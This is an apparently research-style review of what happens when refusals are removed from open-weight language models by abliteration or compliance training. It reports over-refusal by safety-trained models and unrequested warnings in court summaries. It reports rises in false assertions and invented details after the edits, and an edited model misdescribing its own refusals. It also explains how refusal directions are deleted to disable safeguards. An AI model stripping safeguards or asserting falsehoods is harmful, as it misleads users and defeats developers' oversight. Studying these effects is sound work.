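# Does removing refusals from an open-weight language model change its honesty, sycophancy and values?

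## What refusal removal is and what would count as spillover

Refusal removal means altering a language model so that it answers requests its developer trained it to decline. People mostly do this to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns input text into output text. Anyone with enough computing power can download such a model, run it and change it. Nobody can recall the published weights, whereas the developer of a closed model such as ChatGPT can restrict or withdraw it at any time. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article on terrorist misuse of AI, centres its argument on this difference. Someone who downloads an altered model may well use it for ordinary questions too, so it matters whether the alteration also changes how truthful, flattering or optimistic the model is, how it describes itself, and what it values.

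A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing. At that stage it has little tendency to refuse, and it may respond to a question with another question. The developer then trains it into a chat model, which follows some instructions and declines others. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares three ways of teaching a model to decline. In the simplest, the model imitates examples of good answers and good refusals. A variant adds written reasoning to the safety examples, explaining why a request is safe or harmful. Preference training shows the model pairs of answers and pushes it towards the better one.

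Most of the models that Nguyen and colleagues trained this way refused too many harmless requests. On 250 harmless requests worded to look dangerous, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 6.0 per cent before any such training. It refused 59.6 per cent after imitation, 42.8 per cent after imitation with reasoning and 34.4 per cent after preference training. But Google's Gemma-2-9B refused only 0.8 per cent after imitation with reasoning. The researchers trained these versions themselves, so the exact rates do not apply to the chat models that companies ship, but they show why some users with harmless purposes want refusals removed.

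A model can also decline without a flat "no". OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training a model to give whatever part of an answer is safe, along with cautions and alternatives. Such a model withholds information without visibly refusing, which makes it harder to tell what a later modification has changed.

### Two ways of removing refusals

Abliteration edits a model's weights so that it no longer represents the refusal direction, the component of its internal activity along which requests it refuses differ from requests it answers. Compliance training instead trains the model further on examples in which it complies. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a refusal direction in each of 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. When they tried each method on one of these models,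 Llama-3 8B, its refusal rate on harmful test requests fell from 95 per cent to 1 per cent after abliteration and to zero after compliance training.

The two routes could cause side effects in different ways. Compliance training also teaches the model whatever else its examples contain, including their tone. This is a concern because research on emergent misalignment shows that training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model broadly hostile. Abliteration does not train on examples, but it may remove more than refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that the same direction was active on harmful requests in models that had not yet had chat training, and they concede that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. If so, abliteration does not simply undo safety training, and it could also change any trait whose direction overlaps with the deleted one.

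Neither route necessarily removes every refusal. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) found that a selection of modified models complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests on average, compared with 18.8 per cent for unmodified ones. Comparing an original model (the chat model as its developer released it) with a modified model (the same model after someone has altered it to remove its refusals) therefore often means comparing more refusal with less.

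Another point of comparison is the helpful-only model, which a developer trains to answer every request and does not train to refuse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a helpful-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI filtered safety-related requests and refusals out of the training data, then rewarded the model for answering everything. On 44 prompts that tend to draw out malicious or unethical replies, it scored 7 per cent for misalignment. The bad replies came from a few narrow areas, such as dangerous answers to a vulnerable user, and the model showed no general hostility. A helpful-only version of another OpenAI model, o3-mini, still refused in some domains, so the label is approximate.

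Helpful-only models are useful here because they never had refusals cut or trained out of them afterwards. If a trait appears in a modified model but not in a helpful-only version of the same model, the removal is a likelier cause than the mere lack of refusals. Such a clean comparison is rarely available. GPT-4o and Mythos 5.1 are both closed models, and Anthropic included a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 in its tests of automated influence campaigns. Outsiders who study altered open-weight models usually have only the original to compare with.

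### How many modified models there are

In May 2026 NPR reported that Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. The story, which the radio station WYSU carried as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), also cites research by a US counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that abliterated models now outnumber those whose makers removed the safeguards in other ways. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, puts the number of models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or similar at more than 6,500 in July 2026.

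An earlier count is higher because it used broader search terms. Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories by 9 September 2025, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. The search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", so some of those models may have had little done to their refusals. A single account hosted 1,593 of the repositories. One modified model can appear in several repositories in different file formats, and one person may download the same file many times, so these figures don't show how many distinct models or users there are. The NPR figure is the better guide to abliteration in particular, and the tenfold growth since 2024 is clearer than any exact total.

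### The claim that removal is surgical

People who make and share modified models tend to assume that only the refusals have changed. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) summarizes the promise of refusal removal as "remove refusal, change nothing else". The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the tool turns a model into "an answering machine" and "that's it".

The comparison to surgery comes from Arditi and colleagues, whose abstract describes a method that "surgically disables refusal with minimal effect on other capabilities". The claim about capabilities is well supported. They gave the 13 models standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic before and after the edit, and scores fell by less than one per cent on average. However, Alibaba's Qwen 7B dropped from 48.1 to 41.8 on a test of school mathematics, and every model scored lower on TruthfulQA,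 a test built around common misconceptions.

Elsewhere in the paper they go further, writing that "preliminary experiments" suggest no change in the model's "chat personality or behavior outside of refusal". An appendix describes those experiments, all of them on Llama-3 8B. In one, the researchers asked the edited model to repeat a stock refusal sentence, and it did, which shows that the edit had not merely blocked certain phrases. In another, they gave the original and edited models a random sample of harmless instructions and compared the answers. The paper prints the answers to three of these instructions, which asked for a one-sentence summary of a successful small business, a list of foods native to Mexico, and an explanation of two kinds of software. The answers were nearly the same, and the researchers report that they were often identical. The differences were trivial. For instance,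 both models picked the same eyewear company, but the original ended with its number of customers and the edited model with its market valuation.

A change of character would be hard to detect this way. The prompts were requests for facts, such as a list of Mexican foods, which give a model no occasion to flatter anyone or express a view of human beings. The researchers compared the texts by eye and did not score any trait. The model also gave only one answer to each prompt, so the comparison could not have shown a change in how often it does something. For example, a rise from 30 to 40 per cent in how often a model agrees with mistaken users would not be apparent from three answers, or even thirty.

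In the remaining experiment, the researchers listed five requests, some harmless and some that the original model refuses, and asked the edited model which it would accept. It rejected the same ones as the original, but its reasons no longer made sense. It turned down one request because it was "a factual question". The edited model thus described itself as still refusing, even though the edit had nearly abolished its refusals. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge in a heading that the model "may have trouble understanding its new refusal behavior". The word "preliminary" was fair, because these checks would have caught a gross change, such as a model becoming rude or incoherent, but they leave open whether there were subtler ones.

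### Spillover and what can be mistaken for it

Spillover is a change that removing refusals causes in a disposition other than refusal. A disposition is a stable tendency in what a model says or chooses, such as flattering users, as distinct from an ability, such as doing long division. To find spillover, a researcher must compare the modified model with its original on the same questions and rule out three other explanations for any difference.

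Lost capability can look like dishonesty. A model damaged by the editing may give more false answers without becoming less honest, because it has lost knowledge or makes more mistakes. Researchers check for this by testing ability as well as disposition. When Fafuła compared original models with abliterated versions on stock forecasts, every model returned its answers in the required format every time. The modified Gemma model was less specific on one measure, naming a concrete price or level in 85 per cent of cases, compared with 95 per cent for the original. Such checks can rule out general damage more easily than the loss of a narrow piece of knowledge.

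Another possibility is that the refusals had been hiding answers, and removing them would reveal those answers without changing them. This can move an average even when every answer the original model gave stays the same. Suppose the original model declines 40 out of 100 opinion questions and sides with the user in 30 of the 60 it answers, a rate of 50 per cent. The modified model gives the same 60 answers, but it also answers the other 40 and sides with the user in 30 of them, which raises its rate to 60 per cent.

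The same doubt applies to the "bubbly persona" that Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the Nebraska centre, describes in the WYSU story. He says some abliterated models respond to dangerous plans with enthusiasm. This may be a new trait, or it may equally be the cheerfulness that many chat models show towards any harmless idea, now extended to requests they used to refuse. Only a comparison on requests that the original model also answers could show which it is. Fafuła's forecasting task meets that condition, since the original models completed all 10,800 of their decisions without refusing.

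A model that doesn't refuse can still hold back by softening what it says. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports on an abliterated Llama model for translating and summarising court material. A judge model flagged 12.3 per cent of the original model's summaries as sanitised, compared with 3.7 per cent of the modified model's. The modified model left out fewer unpleasant details, which could be mistaken for a blunter temperament.

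That figure also illustrates the last alternative, a measurement artefact, where a difference comes from how the behaviour was measured. The two court models wrote summaries of different lengths, and every summary leaves things out, so length alone could account for part of the gap. Judgements of what counted as sanitised were only moderately reliable, and the researchers chose not to treat the result as a main finding.

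The downloaded files can also introduce artefacts. Fafuła found that the modified Gemma model came with an outdated template, the file that formats a user's text before the model reads it, and that this template had garbled the instructions. Fafuła discarded the whole run and repeated it with the original model's template. In an earlier pilot, the two models had been compressed with different software, and the main result, about how much doubt the models express, did not hold up when Fafuła compared uncompressed versions. Compressed files are common among the modified models that Sokhansanj catalogued because they can run on home computers. Comparing one of them with an uncompressed original measures the effects of compression along with those of removing refusals.

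## The drop in TruthfulQA scores after refusals are removed

A lower score on TruthfulQA is the side effect of refusal removal that researchers have reproduced most often. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published this test in 2021 to find out whether language models repeat falsehoods that many people believe. It has 817 hand-written questions in 38 categories, and each question has a popular false answer. One question is whether juice fasts can detoxify the body. The correct answer is that no scientific evidence shows they can, and the wrong answers include several versions of "yes".

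### How the multiple-choice test works

Most studies of refusal removal use the multiple-choice form of the test, because a program can mark it without judging any prose. In the usual set-up the model doesn't see a list of options or write anything. Researchers give it the question and calculate how probable it finds each listed answer as the next piece of text. There are two scores. MC1 uses one true answer per question and awards a point if the model finds it more probable than every false answer. MC2 allows several true answers and measures the share of the probability that falls on them:

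MC2 = P(true answers) / [P(true answers) + P(false answers)]

Suppose a question has two true answers, with probabilities of 3 and 2 in a million, and two false ones, with probabilities of 4 and 1 in a million. The MC2 score is 5/10, or 50 per cent. If an edit lowers the probability of the first true answer from 3 to 2 in a million, the score falls to 4/9, or 44 per cent, even though the most probable answer is still the same false one. A fall in MC2 therefore does not necessarily mean that the model would answer any question differently.

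The model doesn't write anything in this test, so it cannot refuse. The original model's score already covers all 817 questions, including any it would decline in conversation, so the drop cannot come from counting answers that refusals had kept out of the score.

Some researchers do show the model the answer options. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) describes a version of TruthfulQA in which the model picks from four or five answers. Scores from different versions of the test are not comparable, so the useful figure is the change in score between an original model and its modified copy on the same version.

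### Scores before and after abliteration

Arditi and colleagues made the first systematic measurement, testing all 13 of their models with the settings of a public ranking that scored TruthfulQA by MC2. In the largest model of each of the five families, the score fell by 1.0 points (Llama-2 70B) to 3.5 points (Yi 34B). The same five models' scores on three tests of ability mostly held steady. The changes ranged from −1.4 to +0.1 points on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, and from −0.7 to +1.5 points on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Scores on ARC, a set of school science questions, changed by less than a point in either direction.

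All 13 models scored lower on TruthfulQA after refusals were removed, by 3.2 points on average, compared with an average loss of 0.5 points on MMLU. Each drop on its own is weak evidence, because the random error on a test of 817 questions is between one and two points. But if the edit had no effect and each model were equally likely to go up or down, all 13 would drop only about once in 8,000 tries. Models from the same family are not fully independent, so the true odds are less extreme, but chance is still a poor explanation.

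Results from 2026 show larger losses. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* reports that Llama-3.3-70B's TruthfulQA score fell 7.1 points from 71.5 after abliteration. The model lost 0.7 points on MMLU and 0.2 on a test of everyday common sense, and gained 0.5 on a test of following instructions.

The pattern is much the same in an abliterated version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B that has been downloaded more than 200,000 times. It scores 51.4 per cent on MC2, compared with 58.3 per cent for the original, but loses only 0.7 points on MMLU. Its MC1 score falls from 40.3 to 34.5 per cent, a net loss of 47 questions. MC1 changes only when a true answer gains or loses first place, so the edit changed the ranking of some answers as well as their probabilities.

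In every model family that Arditi and colleagues tested in 2024, larger models lost less, which gave some reason to expect that the effect would fade as models grew. Alibaba's Qwen models lost 4.6 points at 1.8 billion parameters, 3.7 at 7 billion, 2.5 at 14 billion and 1.4 at 72 billion. Newer models do not follow this pattern. Llama-3.3-70B lost about three times the 2.3 points that Arditi and colleagues found for Llama-3 70B. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) deleted the standard refusal direction from four Qwen2.5 models. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, lost 7.5 points, and the 3-billion one lost 3.0. Newer models may have had heavier safety training, but the studies also differ in how they edited and tested the models, so the cause is unclear.

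### Whether other abilities really hold steady

The drop in TruthfulQA scores is only informative if the edit has not damaged the model in general. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) checks for such damage by testing six models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters on 1,000 MMLU questions, once after deleting the refusal direction and once after deleting a random direction. The random deletion is a control that shows how much any edit of that kind disturbs a model. Deleting the refusal direction changed the scores of five models by less than a percentage point. The sixth, Qwen3-32B, fell from 74.7 to 72.6 per cent, but scored 74.8 per cent after the random deletion. Using the same control on TruthfulQA would show how much of the drop there is specific to removing refusals.

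Abliterated models also tend to do worse on harder tests. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports results for four models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, tested on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and difficult reasoning puzzles. The models scored lower after abliteration in all but two comparisons, typically by 5 to 30 per cent of their original score. The mathematics test has only 30 problems, so some of those changes may amount to one or two answers. Even so, the losses are too widespread to support the claim that abliteration lowers only TruthfulQA scores. MMLU and GSM8K may be too easy to reveal some of the damage.

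The kind of edit matters too. In *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport*, Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob (2026) removed refusals from Llama-2 13B by reshaping its internal activity instead of deleting one direction. TruthfulQA fell by 2.2 points, but GSM8K fell by 6.6, from 28.0 to 21.4 per cent. Arditi and colleagues had deleted one direction from the same model, and found losses of 1.4 points on TruthfulQA and 0.3 on GSM8K. The small TruthfulQA loss in the later experiment could easily be part of a broader decline, but that explanation is much less plausible for Llama-3.3-70B or Qwen3.5-27B.

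### Models that lose their refusals through training

Compliance training, which unlike abliteration deletes no direction, can also lower TruthfulQA accuracy. Arditi and colleagues note that Yang and colleagues saw this in 2023.

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, compared several ways of removing refusals on the same two models. Besides abliteration and compliance training, they tried reward training, in which another model scored the answers of the model being trained higher when they broke safety policy. The table gives scores in per cent, and higher is better on every test. ToxiGen tests whether a model can recognise hateful statements about minority groups.

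| Model | Version | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 62.9 | 83.8 | 83.4 |
| | Abliteration | 60.2 | 84.7 | 68.4 |
| | Reward training | 60.0 | 83.7 | 82.9 |
| | Compliance training | 45.9 | 74.6 | 58.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 55.0 | 76.9 | 84.9 |
| | Abliteration | 50.8 | 77.0 | 83.0 |
| | Reward training | 45.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 |
| | Compliance training | 41.4 | 2.4 | 43.2 |

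Compliance training produced the largest drops, but they are little evidence of a change in truthfulness, because the training damaged the models more generally. The Llama model could hardly do arithmetic afterwards, and its score on a coding test fell from 68.3 per cent to zero. A model in that state will do badly on almost any test. Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that they had to keep training until the models complied nearly as often as the reward-trained ones, and that this extra training made the damage worse. Compliance training can do much less damage. After Arditi and colleagues used it on Llama-3 8B, the model still predicted ordinary web text almost as well as the original.

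The reward-trained Qwen model lost 2.9 points on TruthfulQA, about as much as the abliterated version, even though its arithmetic was unchanged and its scores on five tests of science and common sense rose by between 2 and 6 points. The Llama model lost 10 points after reward training. Its arithmetic and coding held, but its common-sense scores also fell, by up to 6 points. Kabir and Tiganj trained each version only once, so the sizes of these changes could differ on a second attempt. But if models lose points on TruthfulQA after such different treatments, the crude removal of a direction cannot be the only cause. Complying with requests the model used to refuse seems to go along with lower scores on this test.

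### Whether careless editing explains the loss

Many modified models come from hobbyists, and the maker of the popular Qwen3.5-27B version describes its own edit as crude. A more careful edit of the same original model lost nearly as much on MC2: 6.2 points, compared with 7.0 for the crude version under identical conditions. The direction for the more careful edit was chosen with the checks that Arditi and colleagues used, which include a test that answers to harmless requests stay the same.

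The careful version did not avoid the loss by keeping more of its refusals, either. It refused none of 39 test requests, while the crude version refused 7 and the original refused 35. The sample is small, but the difference counts against the idea that a cleaner edit does less damage.

Wollschläger and colleagues took the method of Arditi and colleagues as a baseline and used an optimisation procedure to look for a better direction, one that controls refusal but disturbs harmless answers as little as possible. Across seven models, edits using the baseline direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points, while edits using the optimised direction lowered them by 1.8 to 4.4. The optimised direction reduced the loss by about 40 per cent on average and was about as effective at preventing refusals.

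The improvement varied widely. The loss fell from 7.5 to 2.9 points for Qwen2.5-14B, but only from 3.0 to 2.7 for the 3-billion-parameter model. So part of the usual loss comes from deleting more than is necessary, and people who download an ordinary abliterated model still get that part. No attempt so far has eliminated the rest. It may remain because refusing and answering truthfully really overlap, or because the deleted direction is still not precise enough. Which explanation is right depends on the geometry of refusal inside the model.

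### What a lower score could mean

Arditi and colleagues suggest that the drop may come from TruthfulQA's subject matter. The benchmark includes categories such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the topics that chat models learn to refuse. Changing how a model handles sensitive topics would naturally affect its answers in those categories, but might not affect its honesty about other subjects.

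The ToxiGen scores give this explanation some support, because hateful statements are also close to refused topics. Abliterated Qwen2.5-7B lost 15 points on ToxiGen and none in arithmetic. However, abliterated Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1.9 points on ToxiGen while losing more than Qwen did on TruthfulQA, so a larger drop on one test does not always come with a larger drop on the other. Splitting the TruthfulQA loss by category would be a better check. If the explanation is right, questions about conspiracies should account for most of the loss, and questions about juice fasts for very little. Arditi and colleagues report only the overall scores.

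Even if the explanation is right, the change can still do harm. Arditi and colleagues give the example of a TruthfulQA question that asks why the government lies about "the truth that UFOs are alien ships". The original Llama-3 8B did not refuse, but replied that the question rested on a misconception and that no conclusive evidence shows UFOs to be alien ships. The modified model said there was no definitive proof, but then listed reasons why governments "might not openly acknowledge the truth", such as national security and fear of panic. In this case the edit removed a correction, and the new answer would encourage a user who believed the conspiracy theory.

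That is one answer from one model, and another example in the same paper shows the opposite. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, the abliterated Llama-3 70B said that none exists and explained how we know the Earth is round. An abliterated model can evidently still contradict a false premise. Abliteration may make such corrections less frequent, but two examples are too few to show by how much.

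A more basic doubt is that a model that tends to pick guarded wording can score higher on the multiple-choice questions without any more factual knowledge. The test is built around myths, so the true answer is often a denial or a statement that evidence is lacking. Someone who knew nothing about juice fasts could still guess the right answer to the question about them because it is the cautious one.

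A flaw like this usually matters less when researchers compare a model with its own modified version, because it affects both scores. It may matter more here. Refusals are guarded and negative, so removing them could plausibly weaken a model's preference for guarded and negative sentences in general. The modified model might lose no knowledge about juice fasts but become less likely to write "there is no scientific evidence", which would lower its score. Multiple-choice scores cannot show whether users would notice, because that depends on what the model writes when it answers freely.

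*More RLHF, More Trust?* found that chat training lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by 25 per cent on average in the models it tested, and that most of the loss came from the stage in which the model imitates example answers. If newer models behave the same way, reversing their chat training should raise the score. This fits poorly with the explanation that chat training teaches a model to be truthful and to refuse at the same time, so that undoing one undoes the other. However, these results are from 2024, and developers have changed their training since.

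### More faithful summaries of criminal cases

One of the models with the largest TruthfulQA losses also provides the best evidence that removing refusals can make a model more faithful. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* studies models for the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, whose staff use them to draft translations and summaries in several languages. Criminal rulings describe violence and sexual abuse in detail, and the models sometimes refuse to process them or add unrequested warnings. The researchers turned 100 of the most severe passages from public rulings into 5,200 requests in German, French, Italian and English. Abliteration reduced Llama-3.3-70B's refusals from 6.8 per cent to zero and its unrequested warnings from 7.9 to 5.1 per cent.

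This model's share of sanitised summaries fell from 12.3 to 3.7 per cent. The researchers also read some of the summaries themselves and found that the original model sometimes omitted crucial details that the modified model kept. A summary that leaves out what the defendant did misleads a court clerk even if every sentence in it is true.

This does not contradict the TruthfulQA result, because the two tasks require different things. TruthfulQA rewards a model for not repeating false claims that are common in its training data, while a summary has to report what is in the document, however unpleasant. The same caution could easily help a model on TruthfulQA and make it worse at summarizing.

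The gain is less certain than the TruthfulQA loss, however, because the difference in length may explain part of it. A member of the court's IT staff who tried the modified model informally found it wordier than the original. Translations offer a partial check, since translating leaves much less freedom than summarising to omit things. In the translations, the judge model flagged only 0.2 per cent before the edit and 0.1 per cent after it. Three judge models, told to count any softening as an error, also rated the quality of the translations on a five-point scale, and their average ratings fell by 0.01 to 0.09 points after abliteration. So the improvement in faithfulness appears only in the summaries.

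## Whether the model loses knowledge or states falsehoods more readily

A model that does worse on TruthfulQA after abliteration may have lost knowledge, or it may have kept the knowledge but state falsehoods more readily. Both changes produce the same wrong answer. A July 2026 experiment compared what four models represent internally with what they say, before and after abliteration, to try to distinguish the two.

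The experiment addresses the question more directly than any other, but no editor or reviewer vouched for its prose or data. The researchers wrote it up as a draft for an online discussion forum, where a filter for AI-assisted text automatically rejected it. That filter applies to the prose, not the data. The researchers also edited each model only once.

### Reading truth from a model's internal activity

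As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, and researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A linear probe is a simple classifier that divides this space with a flat boundary. To build one for truth, a researcher feeds the model many statements, such as "Lisbon is in Portugal" and "Lisbon is in Spain", and records the point that each one produces. The probe then learns a weight for every number, so that the sum

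score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

comes out positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The h values are the model's numbers, and the w values and b are what the probe learns. The test is how often the probe is right about statements it has not seen. If true and false statements did not produce points in different regions, no set of weights would do better than chance.

If abliteration erased knowledge, the probe should become less accurate, but if it changed only the model's answers, the probe should stay as accurate while those answers get worse.

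For each of 790 TruthfulQA questions, the researchers checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the best true answer than to the best false one. They used these pairs instead of the benchmark's usual multiple-choice lists because several false options in a list often make the same claim, so the option that differs tends to be true. Tricks like picking the odd one out can reach about two-thirds accuracy without the question.

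In a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy hardly changed, from 87.3% to 86.7%. But the share of questions on which the model preferred the true answer fell from 49.9% to 46.3%, a net loss of about 28 questions. The table gives this share for all four models and the results of a second test in which three of them answered freely. The table's figures are percentages of the 790 questions.

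| Model | True answer preferred: original | True answer preferred: modified | False assertion in free answer: original | False assertion in free answer: modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B | 49.9 | 46.3 | 18.6 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 | 42.4 | 42.2 | 47.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 45.6 | 44.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.3 | 51.7 | 31.5 | 30.8 |

Llama's probe also held steady. The model's small fall in preference for true answers was statistically significant under three of four scoring methods, while the falls in Yi and Gemma were not significant under any. The Gemma result conflicts with that of Wollschläger and colleagues, who measured a TruthfulQA loss of 8.3 points in that model, the largest in their study. They used the standard multiple-choice score, which may explain the disagreement, but nobody has scored the same edited Gemma both ways.

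The researchers also tested whether the modified models had merely come to prefer smoother text. False answers are often familiar phrases, such as the claim that swallowed gum takes seven years to digest, while the true answer is plainer. When the researchers adjusted for the length, word frequency and fluency of the two answers, the average change in Qwen and Llama stayed almost the same. However, they did not adjust for whether the true answer is a denial, so the change could still reflect a weaker preference for guarded, negative sentences.

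Denials may also be a problem for the probe. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) warns that a probe can score well by picking up features of the text instead of anything the model knows. Kazei's probe, trained to predict whether a small Qwen model would answer a question correctly, beat the best classifier that saw only information about the question by 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise. A truth probe could similarly do well on TruthfulQA by detecting negation. Abliteration would hardly stop a model from representing the word "not", so such a probe would score the same even if the model had lost knowledge. The July draft does not compare its probe with a text-only classifier. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) points out that truth probes also tend to generalise poorly to new kinds of statement.

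Abliterated models mostly keep their scores on MMLU, which is the better evidence that their knowledge survives. A broad loss of knowledge would have lowered those scores, but a loss confined to the facts that contradict popular myths might not have.

### False statements in free answers

The same researchers also had Qwen, Llama and Gemma answer all 790 questions in their own words, which is closer to how people use a model than choosing between two prepared answers. They registered their predictions and analysis plan beforehand. The models always produced the most probable next word, which removed random variation from the answers. A judge model checked each answer for false assertions without being told which version had written it. An answer counted as false only if a second, stronger judge also flagged it.

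The original Qwen asserted something false in 147 of its 790 answers (18.6 per cent). After abliteration, the model did so in 242 (30.6 per cent), an increase of 12 percentage points. It asserted something false on 115 questions that the original had answered without a falsehood, and stopped doing so on 20 others.

The other 655 answers kept their status, so they don't show which way the edit pushed the model. If it had pushed neither way, 67 or 68 of the 135 changed answers should have gone in each direction, give or take about 6. The split was 115 to 20, about eight times that margin from even, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

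The rate at which Llama asserted falsehoods rose by 5.5 points. Gemma's fell by 0.7 points, or five or six questions, which is no real change. The researchers had named Gemma as a control in advance because its preferences between paired answers had not changed, so they expected it not to assert more falsehoods. The result matched their prediction, which makes it less likely that the judges simply marked down anything an abliterated model wrote.

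Much of the increase in falsehoods comes from invented details added to otherwise correct answers. For example, when asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the original Qwen replied that the tune has no recorded composer, while the modified Qwen confidently but wrongly named one. These details are not popular myths, so the free answers may reveal a different change from the one in the paired scores.

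Part of the rise might also come from longer answers. The measure counts any answer with at least one false assertion, and a longer answer has more chances to contain one. The draft gives no figures for length. If the model is writing more but is no less accurate per sentence, its users would still read more false statements.

The judges' agreement with human labels was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the absolute rates are uncertain. Random errors would tend to shrink the difference between the two versions and could not easily produce a split of 115 to 20. A systematic error could, for instance if the judges tended to mislabel confident statements as false. Both judges come from the same model family and might share such a bias.

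The effect in Qwen is more than three times as large in free answers as in the paired scores. The difference may arise only because each free answer contains several claims, but the format may also matter. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that when a model has to answer a hazardous question by picking a lettered option, its internal activity stays near the harmless end of the refusal scale, whereas a refusal builds up when it answers freely. The July questions were mostly harmless and involved no letters, so the comparison is loose. The finding is still a reason not to assume that a small change on a multiple-choice test means a small change in conversation.

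### Why a common check can miss the change

People who edit models carefully often check the result with KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. For a given prompt, the original model assigns a probability P(x) to each possible next word x, and the modified model assigns Q(x):

KL = Σ P(x) × ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

KL divergence is zero if the original and modified models agree exactly, and it grows as they diverge. The modified Qwen scored 0.034 on ordinary prompts, low enough that the edit appeared to change little besides refusals.

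This figure can mislead, partly because it is averaged over ordinary prompts, few of which invite the model to repeat a popular falsehood. A change that appears only on those few prompts barely affects the average.

Another reason is that the model's preferred answer can change while the probabilities hardly move. Suppose the original model gives a true answer a probability of 55 per cent and a false one 45 per cent, and the edit reverses them. The KL divergence is 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.45) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.55), or about 0.02. The model now prefers the false answer, yet the divergence is below the 0.034 that passed as clean. If the probability of the true answer instead falls from 95 to 60 per cent, the KL divergence is about 0.33, but the model still prefers the true answer.

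The researchers think that Qwen's KL divergence would have been low even on the TruthfulQA questions, because the model was near 50/50 to begin with. They did not measure it, and the inference is weak, because a model could prefer the true answer on 49.9 per cent of questions while being certain of its answer to every one.

### Whether models stop admitting ignorance

The example of the invented composer suggests that a modified model might be less likely to leave a question unanswered. Researchers call it abstention when a model declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge or the question has no answer, and hallucination when it makes something up instead.

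A model's rate of false answers can depend as much on how often it abstains as on how much it knows. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a satisfactory description 38.8 per cent of the time. Llama hallucinated in 30.0 per cent of its responses and abstained in about 31 per cent, while Gemma hallucinated in 58.67 per cent and abstained in under 3 per cent. If abliteration stopped Llama from abstaining, its false answers could double without any loss of knowledge.

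This would also fit the July results, in which Llama asserted more falsehoods after abliteration and Gemma, which rarely abstained to begin with, did not. But a direct test on Llama-3.1-8B counts against it. When Aaliyan deleted the refusal direction in *Two Refusals or One?*, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98 to 16 per cent, while admissions of ignorance rose from 82 to 88 per cent, a change small enough to be chance.

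Aaliyan also compared the refusal direction with a direction for admitting ignorance, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Llama, the cosine averaged 0.049 across the layers and never exceeded 0.183. Single measurements in a Qwen and a Gemma model were also close to zero.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) covered more varied refusals and found a less complete separation between safety refusals and other kinds. It tested three models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Deleting a direction derived from harmful requests largely eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. Deleting a direction derived from a mixture of all these kinds of refusal suppressed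 all of them. How often an edited model still admits ignorance may therefore depend on which refusals the edit targets.

### Questions that have no answer

Many unedited models answer questions they should decline. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, gave 11 models mathematics and programming questions that break a formal rule. One asks for the cotangent of −540 degrees, which is undefined, and models often reply with zero. Yet when given one possible and one impossible question, a linear probe could identify the impossible one about 94 per cent of the time, before the model wrote anything. Du and Hu use "the model knows" to mean only that this signal is present in the model's activity, not that the model will use it.

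The direction for this signal was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with an average cosine of 0.087. Du and Hu measured it after filtering out features that answerable questions share, such as topic and format. Without the filter, the average rose to 0.24, so some of the overlap that other studies report may reflect these features. The models also almost never used refusal language on impossible questions, and samples of 50 from each set contained no outright refusals, so abliteration has little to remove.

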